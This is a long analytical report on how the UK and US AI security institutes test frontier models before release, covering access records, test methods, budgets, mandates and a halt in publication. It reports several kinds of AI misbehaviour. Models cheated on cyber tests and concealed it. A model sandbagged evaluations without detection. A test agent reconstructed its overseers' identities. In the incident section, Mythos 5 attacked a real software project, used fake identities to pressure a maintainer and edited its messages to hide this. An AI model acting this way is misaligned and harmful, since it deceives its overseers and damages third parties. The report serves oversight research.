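The institute had already reported on 26 November 2025 that it had tested "a pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. The minister was therefore silent about at least one company that had given early access, and that silence does not show whether the other three had cooperated or refused.

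Because of this secrecy, the public record depends on what the parties choose to disclose. A company can announce that it has handed over a model and get credit for it, or keep quiet if it has not, knowing that the government will not contradict it. The exception is Google's admission about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came only after press enquiries and a letter from 60 parliamentarians.

### The record up to August 2026

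The table lists major releases for which there is evidence about early access, or about which an official was asked. It is not a complete list of frontier models, and the institutes may have tested models that it omits.

"Confirmed" means the company or an institute has said publicly that the institute had the model before release. "Denied" means one of them has said the institute did not have it before release. "Not disclosed" means officials declined to answer or neither side had announced a test. "Open" means the source in the row does not establish whether the institute had the model before release, though another document may. "No agreement" means the US institute had not yet announced an access agreement with the company, which does not rule out a test.

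| Model | Released | UK institute before release | US institute before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | Not disclosed; unnamed sources say yes | No agreement | TIME |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Confirmed | No agreement; received the UK results | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Confirmed | Confirmed | NIST |
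| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Confirmed | Confirmed | AI Security Institute |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Denied; tested after release | No agreement | TIME |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Confirmed | No agreement | Pichai |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Confirmed (early snapshot) | Open | AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI's latest model as of January 2026 | 2025 | Not disclosed | Open | Parallel Parliament |
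| xAI's latest model as of January 2026 | 2025 | Not disclosed | No agreement | Parallel Parliament |
| Meta's latest model as of January 2026 | 2025 | Not disclosed | No agreement | Parallel Parliament |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Open; tested, timing unclear | Open | AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Open; tested, timing unclear | Open | AI Security Institute |
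| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | Open; tested, timing unclear | Open | AI Security Institute |

The table has no row for Microsoft, which announced its agreements with both institutes only in May 2026 and was not mentioned in the question in Parliament. OpenAI included a section on the UK institute's testing of cyber safeguards in the system card for GPT-5.5. This is further evidence that the model was tested before launch, but not proof, because system cards can be revised, as noted above.

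The UK institute had early access to at least five releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There is no confirmed case for xAI or Meta. The table lists two confirmed cases for the US institute, both from late 2024. The institute has tested other unreleased models since then, as NIST said in May 2026.

Companies announce handovers much more readily than they admit to skipping one, so the five confirmed British cases and single denial don't establish that companies nearly always comply. The table gives a minimum number of early tests, but doesn't show how many releases went untested.

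### Why the totals do not give a compliance rate

Both governments prefer to publish totals. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the UK institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some before and some after deployment, according to Parallel Parliament. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, repeated that figure in December in *Our 2025 year in review*, as evidence that developers continued to work with the institute. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

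These figures show that both institutes are busy and that companies have given them some access. They can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because neither total shows how many major models the companies released while an agreement was in force, or how many of those the institute received in time to test before launch.

A total of "more than 30 models tested" does not measure the share of major models that companies handed over before release. Suppose that 10 of the UK institute's 30 models had reached it before release. The companies would have handed over five out of six of their major models if they had released 12 in that period, but one in four if they had released 40.

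Ten is not a safe guess either. When the British total stood at 16, TIME could identify only three models that the institute had tested before launch. The true number may have been higher, but the institute was also testing models that were already public, such as the five it gave colour names. In 2026 the UK institute evaluated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are free to download, so it needed no company's permission to test them. If the totals include such tests, they can rise even while companies are handing over fewer models.

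The British and American totals cannot be added or compared, because the first counts models and the second counts evaluations, and an institute may evaluate the same model more than once. Both totals may also include the joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

Even with a full list of tests, people would disagree about which releases to count when calculating the share that were tested. OpenAI did not regard GPT-4.1 as a frontier model, and Google did not regard the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a production release. A company that may leave out such releases can report that all its models were tested. The result depends just as much on which companies are counted. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded in May 2026 that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" was now taking part, which is true only if Meta and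 Amazon do not count as major labs.

An answer to the Commons committee's request of May 2024 would have solved most of these problems, because the committee asked the government to name the models, including those the institute could not get. For each model already on the market, the government could give the dates of release and access. Anyone could then work out how often companies complied and how much time the testers had.

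## How a pre-release test is run and what its findings changed

Early access to a model is useful only if the testers can learn something from it in time and the developer acts on what they find. The institute and the developer first agree on what to test and how. The developer then provides a version of the model, the testers run their experiments and report the results, and the developer decides whether to change anything before launch. Most problems in this process make a model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look stronger.

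### Agreeing what to test

Testers start with a way a model could cause serious harm, such as helping an inexperienced criminal break into a company's network, and work out which skills the model would need. UK AISI calls this risk modelling. Testing the harm itself would often be dangerous, so testers choose safer tasks that need similar skills, and they have to show that success at those tasks predicts success at the harmful one. They also have to test enough kinds of skill. The institute found that models performed very differently across types of hacking, so a low score in one type does not rule out a high score in another.

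The British institute designs and approves its experiments and drafts the report of the results before it receives the model. This preregistration saves days when a launch is close and gives senior researchers and outside advisers time to criticise the methods. But a plan made in advance covers the risks the testers already had in mind and leaves little time to follow up anything unexpected.

In October 2024 UK AISI was piloting three levels of testing. Automated tests came first and took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results suggested a worrying increase in capability, staff would probe the model by hand for another one to two weeks. If the increase was large, experts would red-team the model for several weeks, and the institute might also run experiments on how much the model helps people. Testing a model that raised concerns at every level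 could therefore take a month or more, and a developer that allowed only a few days would get only the automated tests. UK AISI described the scheme as an ideal and did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss a danger that the slower ones would catch.

The institute also wanted to decide beforehand which results would cross a danger threshold and what should happen if they did. It had only begun that work in 2024. Without a threshold, a tester and a developer can agree on a score but disagree about whether the model is ready for release.

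### Access and the version tested

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and sees only its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's documentation. British officials accepted a black-box connection in 2023.

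Deeper access lets testers examine more, but also makes it easier for someone to steal the model, reconstruct its abilities or expose it by accident. The Google-funded paper by Hurel and her co-authors is about private evaluators, but the same risks apply to a government institute, which is an obvious target for foreign spies.

Testers also need to know how the model behaves without its safeguards. UK AISI asked developers for the version they planned to release and a second version trained to be helpful without refusing. It also wanted to switch filters on and off, train the model further, and talk to the staff who knew it best. These requests burden developers because a copy without safeguards is more dangerous if it leaks, and the staff who know a model best are usually busy preparing its launch.

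Testers' access was probably limited at first. After Anthropic announced the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the institute had probably received only the most basic access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. The commenter noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn safety features down or off. The claim about Anthropic was inferred from its silence, but basic access is a real weakness, since users with more time may find abilities that the testers missed.

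By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In 2026 the institute could also run the companies' models with the cyber misuse filters disabled.

Testers who want results before launch usually have to test an unfinished model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the version of OpenAI's o1 they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Their staff rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, ran all the tests, found that some problems remained, and ran them all again. This used up part of their limited access period. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher. The test version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned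 for the public one.

Waiting for the finished model would avoid these problems but leave fewer days for testing. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. Google's outside testers did much the same with Gemini 3. Nobody has settled how similar the proxy must be to the released model.

### Running the tests

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the basic procedure in their technical report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff tried the tests on a practice set of tasks, read the results to find faults in their set-up, and corrected the prompts and software. Then they ran the full set. Keeping the practice tasks separate matters because tuning methods on the scored tasks inflates the results.

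In many of these tests the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions to reach a goal. The testers' software sends the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the record. This cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. In a typical cyber task the model has to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target system, so a computer can score the attempt.

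The testers often let a model try a task ten times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This suits hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again if it did not.

Automatic scoring records a failure when a model refuses a task or a tool breaks, even though neither reflects the model's ability. UK AISI looked for such cases in 6,390 transcripts of its tests and found both refusals and faulty tool use, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Reading transcripts corrects some of these errors, but many transcripts are dozens of pages long.

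Refusals are also a problem in alignment tests, which examine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, rather than whether it can. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. When a model refuses a task, testers cannot see whether it would have sabotaged it.

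The AI Security Institute also reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test environment instead of solving the task. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is at the skill the testers meant to measure.

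A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or hide what it can do. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an experiment in which an AI agent inside the institute's isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite precautions against this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the result does not show that Astra would hide its abilities unprompted.

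### The two joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes separately tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Two months later they tested o1 on the first three. They published no safeguard results for o1, perhaps because the version they tested did not yet have all of its safeguards.

To find out whether each model added to the existing danger, the testers compared it with models already on sale. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared o1 with those three and the upgraded Claude. In the first exercise, the testers deliberately tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models to reduce the chance of missing a real increase in danger. This also meant that a small lead for Claude might come from the software.

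The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same exercise.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
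| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% is the most that people have achieved) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Claude did somewhat better than its rivals on most tests, while o1 did about as well as its rivals or worse, except on the American cyber challenges, where it solved every challenge any rival had solved, plus three more in cryptography. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed the transcripts with the US institute's staff.

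The US institute gave both models multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Without extra tools, both scored below human experts in most categories. With access to specialised software, the upgraded Claude did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute also ran biology tests but did not publish its findings.

The scores are imprecise. The American cyber result for o1 has a standard error of 8 percentage points, almost as large as its lead. The upgraded Claude appears in both exercises, so comparing its scores gives a rough check on how repeatable the tests were. Its British apprentice-level score was 36% in the first report and 46% in the second. That level had only 13 tasks when the institute tested o1, so one or two tasks could account for the change. On the American machine-learning test, Claude scored 57% in the first exercise,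 but no comparison model scored above 49% in the second, so Claude's score fell by at least 8 points if the testers ran it again. Changes in the testers' software may explain these shifts, which are as large as most of the differences between models in the table.

The US AISI and UK AISI technical report on o1 also shows signs of haste. It gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46% in the overview and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's summary gives 36%.

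The cyber tests were also too easy to measure the greatest dangers. The British institute rated its tasks by the skill they required, on a scale that went up to that of a well-resourced state. Most tasks required the skills of a technically minded beginner or an apprentice with one to three years' experience, two required an expert, and none required a state's skills. The institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release.

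The most worrying result was that both institutes could get past Claude's safeguards. According to NIST, the US institute succeeded in most cases using publicly known methods, and the British institute found that it could do so routinely. Other companies' models had the same weakness at the time, and a developer may have further defences that the institutes did not test. Anthropic had these findings before the launch, but NIST does not mention any change the company made in response.

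### More capable models and larger budgets

Models have improved a great deal since those tests. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models had begun to complete cyber tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen to more than 40%, from less than 5% in late 2023. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to carry out one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. The institute had used 47 narrow cyber tasks in 2024. By spring 2026 it was using 95, in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

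Testers also need more computing power to see what stronger models can do. To keep tests affordable and comparable, they limit how long a model may work on a task. In the American cyber tests of 2024, a model failed if it had not found the flag after 100 messages. Most models had stopped making progress by then, but o1 was still solving additional challenges late in its attempts. The institutes acknowledged that they had spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person, and that their results might therefore be too low.

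In March 2026 the British institute showed how much a low limit on tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) could understate a model's abilities. Working with the security company Irregular, it gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so low limits had probably affected the results of earlier tests less.

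UK AISI's larger follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the length of cyber task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. It also understates the speed of progress, since the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

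Extra computing power did not help on a set of healthcare questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. It helped most on tasks where a model could check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it worked. Hacking is one of these tasks, so the problem is most serious for the capability that worries governments most.

According to UK AISI, a run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, running 95 tasks ten times each would cost about $9,500, which a government can easily afford. Simulated attacks and budgets above 100 million tokens cost more, and long runs take days of access that testers may not have. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) pointed out that a low-budget test can mislead the people deciding whether to release a model.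 A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also publish the budget.

### Reporting to the developer

OpenAI, like Anthropic, received the institutes' initial findings before its launch in 2024. Testers have to decide how much to tell the developer. If they describe a weakness in detail, the developer can fix it, but a developer that learns exactly how the tests work could train its next model to pass them. This is one reason the companies' early agreement not to log tests matters to UK AISI. In October 2024, the institute was still working out how to tell companies about findings that touched on national security.

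Customers learned the results later than the companies did. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its system card for o1 but said it had not included the results. The institutes published their findings 13 days after release for o1 and 28 days after release for the upgraded Claude.

The developer decides how to respond to the findings. It can retrain the model, strengthen a filter, restrict who may use the product, postpone the launch or do nothing. Retraining takes the longest and may require a new round of tests, so a finding that arrives a few days before launch is much more likely to lead to a new filter than to a new model.

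### The fixes of September 2025

The institutes have received their clearest public credit for the security improvements of September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that the two companies described these improvements in their own posts. UK AISI said its specialists look for vulnerabilities in the companies' systems and help strengthen their safeguards. Both institutes left the companies to describe the individual fixes.

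The companies had little reason to credit the institutes falsely, since doing so meant admitting that outsiders had found flaws in their products. But both institutes described continuing work on the companies' systems, and neither tied the fixes to a model that was still awaiting release. The fixes are good evidence that companies act on what the institutes tell them, but weaker evidence that testing before release changes what a company launches. It is harder for the agreements to bring about a change when the testers find a problem that the company considers minor or can't fix quickly.

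### Fable 5

That situation arose in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, announced on 9 June that his team had found a way past some of the model's safeguards within hours of getting access. The team extended it to some longer tasks in two more days of work, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a method that would work generally.

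The published dates do not show whether the institute had Fable 5 before its release. The institute's testers must have started by about 7 June to have finished that much work by 9 June. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had launched the model only "days" before the US government intervened, which was just before the weekend of 13 June, but did not give the launch date. If Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, the institute had it first, though perhaps only by a couple of days. If Anthropic launched it earlier in June, the institute may have been testing a model that was already public.

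David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the White House had asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable 5 or take it down and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 had it too. It disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 worldwide only after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

Of the published cases, this comes closest to a model being withdrawn because of an institute's finding, but there are two problems with that reading. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were reacting to a different warning, from Amazon, whose researchers had also got past the safeguards. And Anthropic was complying with a legal order from the US government, which it would have had to obey even without an agreement with either institute.

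### Misconduct by Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The British institute discovered by accident that models it was testing had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In late July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

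In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no evidence of harm outside the test.

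All of the actions occurred in ten runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and nine of Mythos 5's 43 (about one in five). The runs influenced each other, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so Mythos 5 would not necessarily behave this way in a fifth of similar tasks.

The institute's mistakes contributed to the misbehaviour. Some prompts misled the model into treating the task as unsolvable by the intended route. OpenAI pointed out that the instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the models were allowed to use the internet. The institute also had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a test. But Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly and no one had told it to deceive anyone.

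In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to examine whether the model knew that its targets were real. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation.

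This routine test could not have influenced the model's launch, because Anthropic had already launched it in June. The best-documented changes were to the institute's methods. It promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task is solvable. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic withheld the later Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, so British testers could not check beforehand whether the behaviour had stopped.

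UK AISI then built a simulation to look for the same kind of misconduct in other models. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated and put no real project at risk.

OpenAI had given a more favourable account when it released Astra on 3 September. It described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its instructions. OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave better in ordinary office work and worse when it has a difficult hacking task and an opportunity to attack somebody else's software. An average over thousands of routine tasks can easily hide a rare and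 serious fault, which is a good reason to have outside testers who choose their own tasks.

On 9 September, before the institute published its result, OpenAI revised its account of the tests, so the institute's post cannot have prompted the change. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Before launch, OpenAI had also tied some of Astra's safeguards to the result of one of its own tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's researchers found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, so the company placed it in its highest category of cyber risk, which required stronger protections during development and before release.

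### Whether a finding has ever delayed a release

There appears to be no documented case of an institute's finding delaying or stopping a release. NIST's summaries of the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 mention no change to either launch, and the institutes' announcements of September 2025 describe repairs but no postponements. Fable 5 was already on the market when Anthropic disabled it.

A delay could easily have happened without anyone outside knowing, because companies rarely announce launch dates far in advance. If an institute reported a serious flaw days before an unannounced launch and the developer postponed it by a month, the public would see a new model arrive, apparently on time. If the developer fixed the flaw first, the public would never see the flawed version, and the system card might describe only the safer one.

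Neither the company nor the institute has much reason to reveal what happened. The company would be admitting that it had nearly released a dangerous product. The institute depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model, and details of the flaw might help people exploit similar ones elsewhere. Testing can also lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards beforehand, because it knows that government specialists will attack them, and the test results would not show this effect.

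But there would also be no evidence if the institutes had never delayed anything. Companies could make the recorded changes without giving up a launch, and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 suggests that a developer will resist when it thinks the testers' finding is minor. Companies can let a test hold up their plans. OpenAI says it introduced alignment tests that could block internal use of Astra before its staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. OpenAI set those tests itself, and neither institute has announced an agreement that lets its own findings block a release.

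## Who the testers answer to and what they may publish

An institute that cannot block a release can still pressure a company by taking a problem to ministers or the public. How far it does so depends on its instructions, budget and director, and on the officials who can tell it to keep a finding private. Both institutes belong to government departments, so politicians can change most of these without passing a law, and both governments have done so since early 2025.

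### Britain's change of February 2025

Peter Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, the day after he signed his department's memorandum with Anthropic. The institute would focus on serious security risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

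Neither subject appeared in UK AISI's first set of results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models working as agents, and safeguards. In early 2024 the institute also listed effects on society among its subjects, and work on bias would have come under that heading. The change still matters to anyone worried about, for example, a model that treats job applicants differently by race, because no other British public body is known to have access to unreleased models.

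In most other respects, testing grew. The institute roughly doubled both the number of models it had tested and its set of narrow cyber tasks from their 2024 levels. It also took up questions that a strict reading of "security" would exclude. It examined whether models would sabotage safety research, and it agreed with Microsoft to study how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. The growth was probably due more to money, staff and the number of new models than to the new name, but Kyle's narrower wording did not reduce the institute's testing.

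The UK institute answers to ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also courts AI companies for investment. A report that embarrassed one of those companies would be awkward for the ministers, but there is no public sign that they have suppressed one. In September 2026 the institute published an unfavourable finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI was one of the department's partners.

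### The American mandate

The US institute was set up in 2023 to develop testing standards. MeriTalk summarised its original mission as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models.

Howard Lutnick presented the institute's renaming in June 2025 as a break with that period. He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never had the power to limit them. Under its new mission statement, the institute became industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI and for joint research. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations of national security risks.

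The second renaming, in 2026, changed almost nothing else. The mission statement NIST now publishes repeats the 2025 text nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". President Trump ordered the new term on 29 September in Executive Order 14434. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the order leaves existing contracts and other documents unchanged. If so, it did not alter the institute's agreements with companies.

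The 2025 text changed which risks the institute looks for and whose interests it serves, though some people saw continuity then as well. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson was right that the institute would keep testing models.

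The institute is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The government did not define "demonstrable". Concentrating on dangers that a test can measure makes sense for a small organisation. But some of the most serious possibilities, such as a model that hides its abilities or acts against its instructions, are hard to demonstrate until something has gone wrong, so a tester who waits for proof may start looking too late.

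However, the words "such as" leave the list open, and staff seem to have used that freedom, since the institute's research blog covers models that cheat in evaluations. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test in July 2026, it is hard to deny that misconduct by models is a demonstrable risk. Bias and discrimination, which the 2023 White House commitments included, are much further from anything on the list.

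Under its mission statement, the institute is also to compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries and track the adoption of foreign AI. It is to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence", but the statement mentions these only in connection with adversaries' systems. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the institute's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products.

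Testing models that anyone can download is useful, but testers do not need access agreements to do it. A report on such a model does not show whether American companies are handing over theirs, and writing it leaves staff less time to test unreleased American models.

The institute's last listed task is to represent the United States abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This can conflict with testing, because if the institute finds that an American model is dangerous, a regulator in Brussels or London can cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules, which the institute is supposed to resist. The US government could reply that competent testing at home is the best argument against regulation abroad, and that the task covers only unnecessary rules. Even so, officials deciding whether to publish a damaging result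 now have a formal reason to hesitate.

The mandate is also easy to change again. Lutnick re-established the institute under its new name in June 2025, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records, and Congress had no part in the decision. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the institute into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make the institute harder to abolish, but most bills that committees approve never become law.

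### Money and staff

The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That puts the British budget at around $80 million. Most of the companies whose models both institutes want to test are American, so the government with more authority over them has the smaller testing budget.

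The cost of staff constrains the institute far more than the cost of computing, since even a full set of cyber tests on one model is cheap. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 and leave nothing for computers, laboratory studies or travel. The institute also has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it tests, and those companies can pay much more. AP described the institute as "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff.

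The US institute can draw on more than its budget suggests. Its TRAINS Taskforce brings in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They have knowledge of weapons and intelligence that the institute could not buy. But they work for other agencies, which can call them back.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support, AP reported. Companies rarely lobby for a larger budget for the body that examines their products. OpenAI may find the tests useful, or it may prefer to deal with one capable federal tester rather than a different regulator in each state. Either way, the request suggests that the institute's small budget does not result from industry-wide pressure.

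### Changes of director

The British institute has changed directors without visible disruption. Oliver Ilott led it in its first year, and Adam Beaumont was in charge by December 2025. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In 2026 the institute lost two more leaders in about three months.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him within days. Accounts of what happened differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials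 had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The Post's version fits the politics of the time. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A director who recently worked for a company the institute tests might favour that company or appear to, which is a reasonable argument against such an appointment. But the department had known enough about Burns to choose him, and if conflicts of interest were the reason, it could have said so. Companies and staff could reasonably conclude that the director's job depends on the White House's opinion of a particular developer.

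Fall took over in April and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July. Arvind Raman became the institute's acting head while continuing to direct NIST, its parent agency. The institute still had no permanent leader in early November.

These changes matter for access agreements because much in them is informal. Fall was director when the May 2026 agreements were announced, but he left before most of the companies' next flagship models were ready. When a company and an institute disagree about which version to test, or for how long, a director who expects to stay is in a stronger position to refuse a poor offer and deal with the consequences than an acting head with another full-time job.

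### The halt in American publication

In early June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the US institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which described a pause in public reports while the government put Trump's executive order of 2 June into effect. The institute was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

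The instruction probably dates from the week between the order and the Journal's report. The sequence of events shows that it did not stop everything.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The US institute publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 16 June | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
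| 26 June | Senator Budd asks the White House to let the institute publish |
| 8 July | The institute completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | The institute publishes that assessment |
| 23 July | The British and US institutes publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model |
| 12 August | The institutes update the Kimi K3 assessment |
| 13 August | Representative Khanna asks why the institute cannot publish some of its work |
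| 8 November | AP reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment a month later. This was well after the reported halt, so officials must have made an exception or lifted the pause for reports of this kind.

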